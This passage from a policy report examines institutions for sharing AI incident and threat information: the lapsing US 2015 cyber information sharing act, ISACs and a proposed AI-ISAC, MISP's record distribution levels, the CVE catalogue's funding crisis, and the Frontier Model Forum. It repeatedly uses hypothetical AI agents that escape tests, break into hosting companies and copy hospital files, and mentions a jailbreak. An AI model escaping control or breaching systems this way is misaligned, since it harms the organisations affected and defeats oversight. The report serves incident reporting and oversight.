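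AIS costs about $1 million a month. CISA told the auditors in 2025 that it had no immediate plans to close the feed, and promised to decide by June 2026 whether it was worth keeping in the long term if the 2015 Act expired.

### A liability law that keeps expiring

The 2015 Act lets companies share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with each other and with the federal government. According to Inside Privacy, a legal blog, it protects companies that do so by limiting their liability, exempting what they share from freedom of information requests, and helping them keep legally privileged material confidential after sharing it. Journalists therefore cannot use a freedom of information request to obtain a protected report, a kind of disclosure that companies might fear after OpenAI's experience in Australia.

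Congress gave these protections a ten-year life and has since renewed them only for short periods.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The original term ended and the protections lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress renewed them until 30 January 2026 |
| 3 February 2026 | After another brief lapse, a new law extended them until 30 September 2026 |
| 2 September 2026 | A stopgap funding law moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 |

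The February renewal applied retroactively from the first expiry, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Companies that kept sharing during the lapses therefore regained their protection, but they could not have counted on this at the time.

In mid-November the protections were still due to expire on 11 December. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that 35 business groups had asked Congress to renew them for another ten years. The House had included a ten-year extension in its annual defence bill, but the Senate's version had none. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will accept a long renewal only if it restrains CISA, whose past work he regards as a threat to free speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026)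 also identifies this demand as the obstacle. The Trump administration wants a simple extension. Although the dispute is about CISA's past work, it also leaves two banks unsure of their legal position when they exchange a server address without involving CISA.

It's hard to tell how much sharing depends on the Act. *Cybersecurity* (2025), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, found that policies and actions under the Act had helped sharing between federal bodies and others. CISA officials told the inspector general that AIS would probably carry less data without the Act. But the security chief of Health-ISAC, the health sector's center, said the lapse had almost no effect on sharing among members, according to Paubox, a company that sells secure email to health providers. He still wanted the law made permanent, or at least extended for another ten years.

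Both accounts may be right. Members of an ISAC know each other and have already signed an agreement, so a few weeks without the Act might not change their habits. A company sending data to the government for the first time has less reason to trust the recipient, and its lawyers would probably be more cautious. A new AI hub would have mostly first-time members, so it would depend more on legal protection than Health-ISAC does.

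The Act would also cover only part of what an AI hub needs. The log of an agent that broke into a company's network would probably contain threat indicators, but the log of one that filled out visa forms probably would not, because that agent exploited no security weakness. The Act would cover evaluation results only where they revealed such a weakness or a defence against it. Because it is an American law, it cannot stop someone from suing a company in another country's courts.

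### Losing a funder, and losing a forum

The Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC) serves state and local governments. The federal government helped pay for it for years, but that funding ended in 2025. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in June, in *Warner unveils bill to restore cyber information-sharing program funding*, that Senator Mark Warner had proposed restoring the funding and had written to every governor asking for support.

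MS-ISAC kept operating after the cut. In September 2026 its parent organisation, the Center for Internet Security, was starting a trial in which state and local governments would use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses in their systems, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). Many of these governments have fewer than five people working on security. They need a hub more than a large bank does but are less able to pay for one. An international AI hub would have the same gap between rich developers and small countries' AI institutes.

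If developers paid most of the costs, smaller members could join, but the hub might hesitate to report a problem with its main funder's model. The OpenAI trial creates a milder version of this conflict, because a hub that relies on a company's technology may be slower to criticise that company.

The government can also abolish the framework under which companies and officials meet. In 2025 the Trump administration abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which had provided one since 2006. Geller (2026) reported in *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* that experts and infrastructure operators objected. The replacement, ANCHOR-CI, did not appear until July 2026, so companies had neither framework for at least six months.

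*CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) reported on 2 July that CISA had established ANCHOR-CI to expand information sharing. Geller's article, republished twelve days later, still described the framework as a proposal, so it may have been some way from full operation. According to an earlier Cybersecurity Dive article, CISA planned for the framework to allow working groups on single topics, such as undersea cables, and to include operators that had no clear place in the old one. AI incidents could be the topic of one such working group.

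### The AI-ISAC and the group that overtook it

The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, asked the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Department of Homeland Security, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the US AI institute at NIST) to set up the AI-ISAC. Cybersecurity Dive notes that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an economic sector. AI companies would probably use it to share threat information and brief the government, which could then warn businesses about new attacks or about weaknesses in AI models.

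Six months later, in February 2026, the center was still only a proposal in a draft memo. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters that the memo contained several options and that he knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Officials had not decided how government and industry would share its leadership. Andersen did not want the center to duplicate the work of private groups, or to be designed so poorly that AI companies would set up "a separate, parallel group". The leading developers already had their own information exchange at the Frontier Model Forum.

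In June 2026 President Trump began a separate effort by ordering the Treasury, the National Cyber Director, the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency to bring AI developers together with the companies that run essential services. The White House announced the resulting coordination group in July, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Members are to share the software flaws that advanced AI models find, so that several companies do not waste time on the same flaw. The group includes developers of open-source models, though the White House did not name any of the developers.

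The coordination group took weeks to announce, while the AI-ISAC spent months in discussion, perhaps because the group's purpose is narrower. If an AI model finds a flaw in software that hospitals use, the hospitals want to know, and the model's developer has little reason to keep the flaw private. The AI-ISAC would also have to handle weaknesses in developers' own models, which they have more reason to keep private. The coordination group therefore does not replace the AI-ISAC. As announced, the group has no role in collecting reports of agents escaping from tests.

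The change of hosts may also cause trouble, because a new hub does not automatically inherit the contacts and trust that an older one has built. The Department of Homeland Security was to lead the AI-ISAC but is not among the four bodies that Trump told to create the coordination group. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, found that CISA had also been missing from public discussion of the Super Intelligence Force, the task force created in October. Experts told Geller that without CISA the task force could struggle to work with companies that run critical infrastructure.

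At a meeting on 12 November, the task force discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services could report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters story. It also discussed national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents. It adopted no rule and created no new legal protection, and the Act that already offers some protection was due to expire a month later.

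### Does AI need its own center?

IT-ISAC would prefer that the government use the existing centers. It argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that others, such as phishing and malware, have no ISACs of their own. IT-ISAC already has forums for discussing AI threats, and the sector centers share information through the National Council of ISACs. The centers also know their members' systems, so they can adapt a warning for a hospital or a power station. Officials can already send intelligence about AI threats through these channels.

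IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome because a new center could compete with it for members and attention. Its argument is still persuasive for attacks that people carry out with AI. A fraudulent email does the same damage whether a person or a model wrote it, and FS-ISAC can warn banks about either. Thefts of an AI company's secrets would also fit quite well within the existing centers' work, because AI developers are technology companies.

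The argument is much weaker for control incidents, which have no outside attacker. A bank's security team can block a criminal's server, but it can do little about an agent that misbehaves because of how its developer trained it. The developer has to fix that, with help from researchers who understand the model. A center built to track hackers might not recognise the problem or have anyone to send it to. Control incidents are therefore the best reason for a new body, although the Action Plan emphasises security threats and barely anticipated them.

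Existing channels are also slower than IT-ISAC implies. In GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), one organisation outside the federal government said the FBI had briefed it on a cyber threat about five months after it was identified.

But the same GAO review gives a reason to hesitate before creating an AI-ISAC, which would add another method to a system that nobody has fully assessed. GAO examined 14 federal agencies that used 11 methods of sharing threat information. CISA and the FBI sent information to all 16 critical infrastructure sectors, while the other 12 agencies dealt with their own sectors. GAO asked CISA to work out whether this was the best mix of methods and whether to retire some. Two years later, CISA could describe extra briefings it had arranged but had not shown that it had compared them with the other methods.

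Cost also favours putting a small AI team inside IT-ISAC. Gekker and colleagues report that the experts who ranked information and incident sharing second for importance ranked it only sixth for cost-effectiveness. The team could start sooner than a new organisation, using IT-ISAC's existing membership agreement and contacts abroad. It could handle attacks involving AI at once, and take reports of control incidents if developers agreed to supply them. If they refused, the government would have learned that a new organisation would not have been enough, without having paid for one.

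### A fusion center for secret intelligence

An ISAC mostly handles unclassified reports from companies. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, wants an "AI threat fusion center" for classified information. In the US, a fusion center is a place where several agencies combine what they know about a threat. Developers can see what people ask their models to do, while intelligence agencies may know which foreign programmes or armed groups are looking for help with a weapon. Each could interpret its own evidence better if it had some of the other's.

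Hersman cites a dispute over Anthropic's models to show what goes wrong without such a body. On 12 June 2026 the US government forced the company to withdraw Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. Anthropic said the trigger was a narrow jailbreak that did not defeat its safeguards in general. The company restored both models on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. In Hersman's view, the two sides had no shared facts and improvised the procedure.

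Hersman expects sharing information about biological threats to be harder than sharing it about hacking. Cyberattacks are common, so companies and governments have had practice in sharing information about them. Attempts to misuse biology are rare, the evidence is often highly classified, and no regular channel exists between the agencies and the AI companies. These are good reasons to build the channel before an emergency. The usual ISAC model would be insufficient, however, because an ISAC learns from a steady supply of similar attacks and a biological hub might receive reports of almost none.

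Two other organisations have made related proposals, both of which would have the government give developers information as well as collect it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has proposed a federal "fusion point" for information about AI risks, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology wants the government to share intelligence with leading developers.

The main domestic obstacle would be a lack of trust between developers and the government. Hersman concedes that the government's treatment of Anthropic damaged trust, and a developer might well hesitate to send early warnings to officials who could use them to take its product off the market. The center could separate the people who analyse reports from those who decide on restrictions, much as NASA receives pilots' safety reports while the FAA keeps the power to punish pilots. In an emergency, though, officials would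 be under pressure to ignore that separation.

Foreign partners would find the center harder to use than an ISAC. FS-ISAC can admit a foreign bank under its own membership rules, but American agencies would have to approve each release of classified intelligence to another country. An AI institute in Kenya or Brazil might receive only a short warning without evidence. Such a center could still help those countries if it routinely produced unclassified versions of its intelligence for an open hub. These would list the steps to take and leave out how the agencies learned of the threat.

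## MISP: threat data exchanged directly between organisations

MISP, originally short for Malware Information Sharing Platform, is a free, open-source program for storing and exchanging threat data. An organisation can use it to send a warning straight to the partners it chooses, whereas an ISAC's analysts check a warning before other members see it. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, maintains the program with many outside contributors.

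MISP began in military circles, and by 2021 more than 6,000 organisations were using it, according to *A workflow and toolchain proposal for analyzing users’ perceptions* (Stojkovski and Lenzini, 2021). The MISP project's *Who Uses MISP* lists national security agencies, NATO units, banks, hospitals and police forces. It also lists ISACs, because a hub can use the same program to distribute its warnings. Organisations that share through one server form a community. CIRCL's community has more than 800 members, according to the MISP project. Some, but not all, communities exchange records with others.

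### Linking two servers

An organisation can use MISP through a website that someone else runs, but CIRCL's *MISP* strongly recommends that organisations run their own server if they can. A local server stores copies of partners' records, so staff can search them without revealing what they are looking for, whereas a federated query is sent to the other members. AI labs would value this privacy, since competitors could infer from a search for a particular flaw that the searcher has the same problem.

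Suppose a Japanese lab and the UK AI Security Institute each run a server. To let the institute collect its records, the lab creates an account for the institute and issues a secret key. The institute enters the key on its own server and turns on "pull", which makes the server request new records on a schedule or when someone asks. The lab can also "push" each record to the institute on publication, but the institute must first give the lab an account and key. Either side can stop an exchange by revoking the key it issued.

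CIRCL's *Synchronization and Sharing*, a manual for MISP 3.0, explains why partners might use both push and pull. Push is faster, but a scheduled pull can recover records that a partner missed during an outage.

Partners can also filter a link, for example to block any record labelled TLP:RED. Without a filter, a TLP:RED record can travel as far as its distribution level allows, because the label does not restrict sharing by itself.

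### One record on three servers

Whoever creates a record gives it one of five distribution levels. For example, suppose the Japanese lab records the address of an outside server that its escaped agent contacted. The lab is linked to the UK institute, which is linked to a British lab, but the two labs are not linked to each other.

If the Japanese lab chooses level 2, "connected communities", and pushes the record to the institute, the institute's copy drops to level 1, "this community only". The institute's server cannot push a level 1 record any further. But the British lab has an account on that server, which makes it part of the institute's community, so it can pull a copy. That copy drops to level 0, "your organisation only", so the British lab's server does not pass it on.

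| Level the Japanese lab chooses | UK institute's copy | British lab's copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0: your organisation only | None | None |
| 1: this community only | None by push, level 0 by pull | None |
| 2: connected communities | Level 1 | None by push, level 0 by pull |
| 3: all communities | Level 3 | Level 3, with no limit on further hops |
| 4: sharing group | Only if the group's rules include it | Only if the group's rules include it |

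These results apply to ordinary links between separate organisations. The level names can mislead a sender. A record marked "this community only" can leave the lab's server if a partner pulls it, and the reach of a level 2 record depends on how two other parties have set up their link. A lab that needs certainty should use a sharing group, which lists the organisations, and if necessary the servers, that may receive the record.

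Each part of a record can have its own sharing level. If that differs from the level of the whole record, the narrower one applies. The Japanese lab could send the address to everyone but let only a few trusted partners see its account of how the agent escaped.

It's unclear how well users understand these rules. Stojkovski and Lenzini designed a way to test this but reported no results. In a separate survey by Stojkovski, Lenzini and colleagues, *What's in a Cyber Threat Intelligence sharing platform?* (2021), users found MISP valuable and interesting, but their ratings for ease of learning put it in the worst quarter compared with 452 other products. Only 13 of the 74 participants had attended a training session. The researchers warn that people who don't know who will receive a record may share too much or too little. The MISP project's *misp-guard* partly addresses this risk by filtering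 data between servers and blocking records with chosen levels or labels.

### Formats that work with either design

Not every organisation uses MISP, so organisations also need a format for threat data that other programs can read. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a standard format for describing threats, with set fields for details such as malware, attackers and server addresses. TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) is a protocol for moving STIX data between computers. A TAXII server holds collections of records, which authorised users can read or add to.

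Neither standard determines who runs the server, so an ISAC could run one for all its members, or two companies could share one. MISP can convert its records to STIX and send them to a TAXII server, so a bank could push a warning directly to a partner's MISP server and send the same warning to its ISAC. This makes NIST's suggestion of combining peer-to-peer sharing with a hub easier to follow, because staff write the record only once. CIRCL cautions that the conversion may not preserve every MISP feature, so a sender should check that any limits on who may see the record still apply after it arrives.

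Governments could likewise agree on a format for AI incidents before they settle the harder question of whether to build a hub. The format would need more than the usual fields for cyberattacks, because indicators such as server addresses cannot explain why an AI agent ignored its instructions. MISP's data model is flexible enough that some communities use it for disinformation and drone monitoring, but one user in the survey by Stojkovski and colleagues complained that it was too centred on indicators.

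### Who contributes, and how good the data are

The most detailed evidence on a large sharing community comes from the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, which volunteers founded in March 2020 to track criminals exploiting the pandemic. More than 4,000 people and organisations joined within three months. The coalition pooled its data and published a single list of malicious web domains instead of running a network of MISP servers, so it is better evidence of how members behave than of how peer-to-peer links work.

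*Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) found that only 47 of the 738 users accepted into the coalition's group for submitting threat data submitted any, and that ten of those 47 supplied 90 per cent of the total. Most of the published list came from security companies. Contributions to an AI network would probably be just as uneven, because a few developers hold most of the records.

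The coalition checked submissions with VirusTotal, a service that combines results from many security scanners. It generally listed a domain automatically only after ten scanners had flagged it. Only about 5 per cent of the domains users submitted reached the list.

The researchers found few errors after the check. Of the 250 newly listed domains they visited, three were legitimate sites, or about 1 per cent. The true error rate may be higher, because 71 per cent of the sites were unavailable by the time they looked. Among the 29 sites they could classify as abusive or legitimate, the three errors amount to about one in ten, but that sample is too small to establish the rate.

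Existing defences, such as browser warnings, had acted before the list did on 58.4 per cent of its domains. The share was only 25.1 per cent for domains with names related to COVID-19, so the list was more useful against the new threat. Quad9, a service that blocks harmful sites, had at one point been blocking only 30 per cent of the listed domains, but it blocked almost all of them after adopting the list.

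Domains related to COVID-19 made up only 2.6 per cent of the list. Before the coalition automated its checks, the share had been as high as 73 per cent, though the list was much shorter. Waiting for ten established scanners to agree favoured threats that security companies already knew about. An AI hub that required several labs to confirm a failure before issuing a warning would have the same problem. It could instead send unconfirmed reports, clearly labelled, to a small group and warn everyone else after checking them.

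Confirmation is hard to get because different sources record different attacks. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*, compared data from two expensive commercial suppliers that claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers. Only 2.5 to 4 per cent of the indicators, depending on their type, appeared in both suppliers' data, on average about a month apart. Earlier research had found that no two free public feeds overlapped by more than 10 per cent.

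Such low overlap is a good argument for exchanging data, since each source has something the others lack. But it doesn't favour peers over a hub, and none of these studies measured the speed or accuracy of a network of linked MISP servers. Organisations that have MISP may also not use it for all the threat data they share. Henttonen and Rajamäki interviewed security experts at large Finnish energy, health and transport organisations and found that a significant share of regional threat data was still sent by email and chat.

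### What an exercise found about distributed networks

In April 2024, more than 2,200 people from the United States and 11 partner countries rehearsed their response to a fictional cyberattack. According to CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), participants valued distributed networks for their speed and familiarity but thought they could be more useful. CISA used "distributed" to mean ISACs and fusion centers, which are themselves hubs. The exercise did not compare them with directly linked servers, so this finding is not evidence for MISP's design.

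The international part of the exercise is more relevant to AI. Governments could tell each other in general terms what was happening, but they often lacked the authority or the means to share technical details. They considered much of the information from companies too sensitive to send abroad. Choosing different software would not remove that barrier, because a government still could not send a foreign partner records it may not release.

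Participants also said they shared information faster and more openly with people they already knew. MISP can send a record automatically, but the two organisations still have to trust each other enough to exchange keys. CISA's report recommends naming a single American contact for foreign partners during an incident, much like the contact list that would have helped in the Medicare case.

### Copies, errors and repeated work

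Once another server has a copy of a record, the sender cannot take it back. Changing a filter affects only future transfers. The sender can publish a correction, which will follow the same links as the original, but a partner that has since disconnected won't receive it.

Some communities deal with this through their rules. The ECB's *Cyber Information & Intelligence Sharing Initiative* (2020), a rulebook for a group of European central banks and financial infrastructure operators, requires an expelled member to delete all the data it obtained. The rulebook is not legally binding, so the group has to rely on the expelled member to comply.

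Hubs cannot recall copies either, as Interpol's deleted notices show, but a hub can stop a bad record before anyone receives it and keep a list of everyone it sent the record to. In a chain of peers, the original sender may not know who has a copy.

The quality of records also varies, because no central team has to approve them. MISP lets recipients propose corrections, which the owner can accept or reject, and report "sightings", which can mean that they saw the same threat or that it was a false alarm. CIRCL also advises organisations to review incoming data before using it or passing it on.

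This review can create a lot of repeated work, because every recipient of a doubtful record has to decide whether to trust it. CIRCL says one of MISP's aims is to avoid duplicate work, and the program automatically links related data and lets partners read each other's analysis. That saves a team from investigating the same malware twice, but the team must still judge the source, which a hub could do once for everybody.

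Peers also usually know who sent a record. MISP lets an organisation avoid this through delegation, which means asking another organisation to publish the record for it. The intermediary keeps the author's name private, as a hub would, but the author can choose a different intermediary each time.

### Central servers in a peer network

Running a separate link to every partner is tedious, so many organisations connect to one large server. In *MISP Threat Sharing*, the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium invites organisations to synchronise with a central server that it runs. Every member of the European financial group connects to a central server at CIRCL. MISP can support a peer-to-peer network, but these communities have used it to build hubs.

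If the central server failed, members with their own servers would keep their copies of old records and could exchange keys to link up directly. Members that use only the central website would lose access to everything until the server came back. An AI network could prepare for this by having each member set up a few direct links in advance, even if members normally used the hub.

The financial group has rules that make capture harder. Its secretariat moves to another member every 18 months, members share the cost of outside services equally, and they decide by consensus or, failing that, by majority vote. Regulators cannot join as regulators, and a member central bank must separate its security staff from its bank supervisors as far as the law permits. AI institutes that also advise regulators could adopt a similar separation. Sharing costs equally would be harder to copy because AI developers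 are richer than small countries' institutes.

All MISP users also depend on the same code, however they connect. In June 2026, *CVE-2026-10854*, a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, described a flaw that could show users the type and description of other organisations' private threat categories. *CVE-2026-86418*, from Croatia's response team, CERT.hr, described another flaw that let users discover organisations that should have stayed hidden. In an AI network, the membership list alone might reveal which labs were secretly cooperating with a government.

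Developers fixed both flaws. The code is shared, so one fix can protect every community, but each organisation has to install it on its own server. CIRCL has an unusually large role because it maintains MISP, runs several large servers and supports a decentralised system for numbering software vulnerabilities. If it lost its funding, users could legally keep running and changing MISP, but someone else would have to find and fix new flaws.

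## The CVE catalogue: a world register with one paymaster

The Spanish notice about a flaw in MISP had the number CVE-2026-10854 in its title. Security teams in Madrid, Tokyo and Nairobi can use that number to confirm that they mean the same flaw. It comes from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a catalogue that has given publicly known software flaws one identifier each since 1999. Companies and governments around the world rely on CVE, but only the US government pays for it, and in April 2025 the funding contract came within a day of lapsing.

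Suppose two scanning tools examine a hospital's web server. One reports an error in how the server handles images, and the other warns that an attacker could take control of the machine. Without a common identifier, the hospital's staff have to work out whether these are one problem or two. If both tools give the same CVE number, the staff know they need only one fix and can use the number to find the manufacturer's advice.

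CVE records are short, public descriptions of flaws and don't include victims' logs, so confidentiality is less of a problem than it is for AI incidents. The catalogue is also incomplete by design. CISA, which sponsors it, tells federal agencies that the numbering rules exclude some flaws, including many that are specific to one web service. The weakness in Services Australia's portal may well be one of the excluded flaws.

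### Hundreds of organisations, one centre

MITRE, the non-profit that also pools flight data for ASIAS, has run CVE from the start. By 2016 the programme could not keep up with demand, because every request for a number went through MITRE. The CVE Foundation (2025), a non-profit set up by members of the programme's board, describes this as a failure of a "hub-and-spoke system". The board responded by letting more organisations assign CVE numbers themselves. These organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities, grew from 23 in 2016 to 453 in 40 countries by April 2025.

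Each authority covers a defined area, such as one company's products. When a researcher reports a flaw to the right authority, its staff can reserve a number through an automated service and later send the finished record straight to the catalogue, without needing MITRE to approve each number. Bodies called "roots" recruit and manage the authorities, and MITRE and CISA run the top level. MITRE also operates the shared computer systems and has the final say over the programme, while the 24-member board mostly advises.

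Delegation removed the bottleneck, but the quality of records is still a problem. Organisations had published more than 67,000 new CVE records in 2026 by mid-September. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports a forecast of 96,000 for the full year, partly because AI tools are finding flaws faster. Tom Alrich, a specialist in software identifiers, says in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) that a large and growing share of new records lack a machine-readable name for the affected software, so a computer cannot easily tell which of a hospital's programs has the flaw. The CVE Foundation adds that numbering authorities still lack good tools for coordinating with each other and avoiding duplicates.

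### Two days in April 2025

On Tuesday 15 April 2025, MITRE vice-president Yosry Barsoum warned the CVE board by letter that the contract to run the programme would expire the next day. The letter leaked almost immediately. In *CVE Marches On*, Beardsley (2025), a board member, recalls hearing about it in about a dozen private chats before seeing the email. CISA at first confirmed that the contract was due to expire, according to ITPro's *MITRE CVE program handed last minute reprieve amid funding lapse concerns*.

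That night CISA used an option to extend the contract, and on Wednesday 16 April it announced that the extension would last 11 months. Barsoum said the agency had found "incremental funding" (Virginia Business, 2025). At a board meeting that day, CISA and MITRE repeatedly assured members that the programme would continue. Government Technology wrote that the contract did expire on Wednesday before the funding came back, but CISA said it had acted the night before, and the service never stopped.

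Two organisations announced alternatives on the same Wednesday. The CVE Foundation proposed moving the programme to a non-profit with several funders, a plan its founders had spent a year preparing. CIRCL announced GCVE, a decentralised numbering scheme. The EU's own vulnerability database, already in development because of an EU directive, opened in May.

A lapse in funding would probably have caused damage slowly. Many organisations hold copies of old CVE records, and numbering authorities could have kept using any numbers they had already reserved. One security company, VulnCheck, reserved blocks of numbers for this purpose. But once those ran out, nobody would have had the authority to issue more, and companies would have started inventing their own. A hub that sends urgent warnings would have much less time to find a replacement funder.

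### Who pays now

The 11 months of funding were due to end in March 2026. On 21 January, CVE Board members heard that there was "no funding cliff in March" and that planning extended well beyond that month, according to the minutes (CVE Board, 2026). CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract by early March. Pete Allor, a board member and co-founder of the CVE Foundation, understood that the programme had previously competed for whatever was left in CISA's budget but now had guaranteed money.

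CISA therefore still pays for everything, and in September 2026 it promised to keep doing so "into the foreseeable future". The new arrangement is safer than the old one, but outsiders cannot tell how much safer because its terms are secret. MITRE refused a board member's repeated requests to see the contract, and a freedom of information request went unanswered. CISA has also lost money and staff since the crisis.

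Congress could make the programme harder to abandon by putting it into law. CISA officials have warned that rigid rules could prevent the programme from adapting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). Some European governments also worry about Washington's control of the catalogue, which a law could strengthen.

### Three responses, three different failures

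The alternatives are easy to confuse because all of them gained attention from the same crisis. Only the foundation would replace the paymaster.

| | CVE Foundation | EU database | GCVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure it addresses | The only funder stops paying | American databases become unavailable to Europeans | The central office is slow or stops working |
| Remaining dependence | The foundation itself | CVE, for most new numbers | A central directory, which others can copy |
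| Duplicate or conflicting records | Few after a full handover, many if CISA kept a rival catalogue | A second number for each flaw, normally linked to the first | Several records for one flaw, by design |
| Position in late 2026 | Has not taken over CVE | Operating | Operating alongside CVE |

The foundation wants to be funded by grants, sponsorship and donations, with an endowment to cover bad years. Other governments cannot contribute to the present programme because MITRE runs it through a research centre that only the US government may fund. Andersen, writing for CISA in *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*, argued that a private operator would have conflicts of interest and that industry might capture the catalogue. CISA was defending its own role, but the risk is real because software companies would be likely donors and the catalogue lists flaws in their products.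 The foundation says its rules would prevent any party from gaining undue influence. It began to reconsider its plans once the new contract was in place, and Allor suggested that working with the existing programme might be better than fighting it.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the European database. It collects records from CVE and other sources, adds information, and gives each new entry an EUVD number on top of the CVE number, according to the official answers in beSpacific's *European Union Vulnerability Database*. If the American sites went down, Europeans could still look up flaws already recorded. An engineer quoted in Security Boulevard's *EU Stakes Out Digital Sovereignty With Vulnerability Database* (2025) welcomed a second source but pointed out that companies now had one more database to monitor.

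ENISA has become more involved in CVE since the crisis. It now manages numbering authorities in Europe as a root and hopes to reach the top level, alongside MITRE and CISA, in 2026 or early 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Cybersecurity Agency ENISA Seeks Top-Tier Status in CVE Program* (2026). Meanwhile, CSO Online reports discussions about amending the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to refer to an ENISA identifier instead of CVE. That would protect Europe from another American funding crisis, but a flaw could then have two official names, and somebody would have to keep the links between them accurate.

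Few countries could follow the EU's example alone. RSIS (2025), a Singaporean research school, doubts that Singapore's own research could fill a useful database. It suggests that Singapore could host one, with partner countries in south-east Asia keeping copies so that no single failure would take it offline.

GCVE goes furthest in removing the centre. Each numbering authority receives a prefix and then chooses its own numbers. The security database VulDB has the prefix 100, so its entry VDB-305076 becomes GCVE-100-305076, according to VulDB's *Global CVE Allocation System*. Existing CVE records fit under the prefix 0, so CVE-2023-40224 becomes GCVE-0-2023-40224. The prefixes prevent two authorities from accidentally issuing the same number, but two authorities can still give different numbers to the same flaw.

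GCVE treats this as an advantage, because a manufacturer and an independent researcher may honestly disagree about a flaw. Authorities can label how their records relate, for example as "equal", "subset", "overlap" or "opposes", and users decide whom to believe. A large bank can write software to apply its own rules of trust, but a small hospital may have nobody who can judge which record to trust when one lists a flaw as critical and another lists the hospital's software version as unaffected.

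*GCVE*, a design paper from CIRCL (Dulaunoy, 2026), lists as future work better guidance on duplicates and conflicts, and studies comparing the speed and accuracy of central and decentralised systems. It's therefore too early to say whether GCVE's speed is worth the extra confusion. The scheme also has a small central component, a digitally signed directory of authorities and where to find their records. If CIRCL stopped maintaining the directory, others could copy it and continue, but they would have to agree on who assigns new prefixes.

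### Common names for separate records

Separating the identifier from the services that use it simplifies much of the argument about CVE. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* proposes a single global catalogue, with several funders and shared governance, that would do little more than issue identifiers and maintain basic records. Countries or regions would build their own databases and warning services on top of it, as the EU already does with its database. Hundreds of organisations can receive reports and assign numbers if they follow the same naming rules.

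AI incidents have no equivalent of the CVE catalogue. If an American developer's agent escaped from a test, broke into a French hosting company, and used its servers to copy files from an Australian hospital, each country would record the part that concerned it.

| Country | Name of the entry | What the file describes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Control incident | The agent's escape from the test |
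| France | Computer intrusion | The break-in at the hosting company |
| Australia | Health data breach | The copied patient files |

A researcher who combined the three lists would count a single failure as three incidents, and might take them as independent evidence of a widespread weakness. The three governments might also investigate for months without realising that they should talk to each other.

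A shared identifier could prevent this without moving any of the files. The first authority to learn of the event would issue a number with its own prefix, and the developer would have to quote it when notifying anyone else. France and Australia would keep their own names, definitions and logs, and add the number to their files. The common register would need only the number, the date and a contact at the issuing office. An Australian official could then call the American office about the right case, and each government would still decide what to disclose.

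This works only if somebody knows the events are connected. In the five days between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's, the victim and the developer might each have obtained a number for the same break-in. An authority could later use GCVE's "equal" label to link the two numbers without deleting either.

The register would also need a rule for counting incidents. CVE aims for one record per flaw, but the boundaries of an AI incident are less clear. The activity that OpenAI found at four Australian bodies could count as one incident or four. Developers would usually prefer the lower count, so they should not decide alone. One workable rule would give each agent run a main number and each affected organisation a number under it.

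CVE numbers would work poorly as incident identifiers, because a single software flaw can lead to many incidents, and an agent that files a false police tip may exploit no flaw. An AI incident register could instead cite the CVE number of any flaw involved. The two systems might be easier to connect if CVE marked its AI-related records, and in May 2025 the CVE Board (2025) heard of plans to define tags for them.

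If an office numbered its cases in order, outsiders who saw only the numbers could tell from a jump from 12 to 40 in a month that something had gone wrong. Random numbers would prevent this. The register could also hide entries from the public until the issuing authority agreed to release them.

A register this small would be cheap enough for several governments to fund together, and each of their AI institutes could keep a full copy. The governments could also avoid MITRE's position in 2025 by publishing the funding agreement and requiring a year's notice from any government that wants to leave.

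## The Frontier Model Forum: an exchange run by the AI companies

The leading American AI developers already have an exchange through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. In March 2025 every member signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to the models, and dangerous abilities the companies discover. Outsiders know what kinds of information the agreement covers, but very little about how much the companies have shared.

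### Members and governance

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The executive director listed the same six members, all American, when he testified to a House subcommittee in June 2026 (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*). xAI, now part of SpaceX, is not a member, and neither is any startup or smaller company, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The French developer Mistral and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not members either.

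The criteria in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* do not mention nationality. An applicant must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must also publish guidelines for managing their risks, have a safety review that can delay or stop a release, and commit to supporting the Forum financially for at least three years. For membership, a frontier model is one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A company somewhat behind the leaders could therefore qualify, but a hospital software firm that builds on another company's model probably could not.

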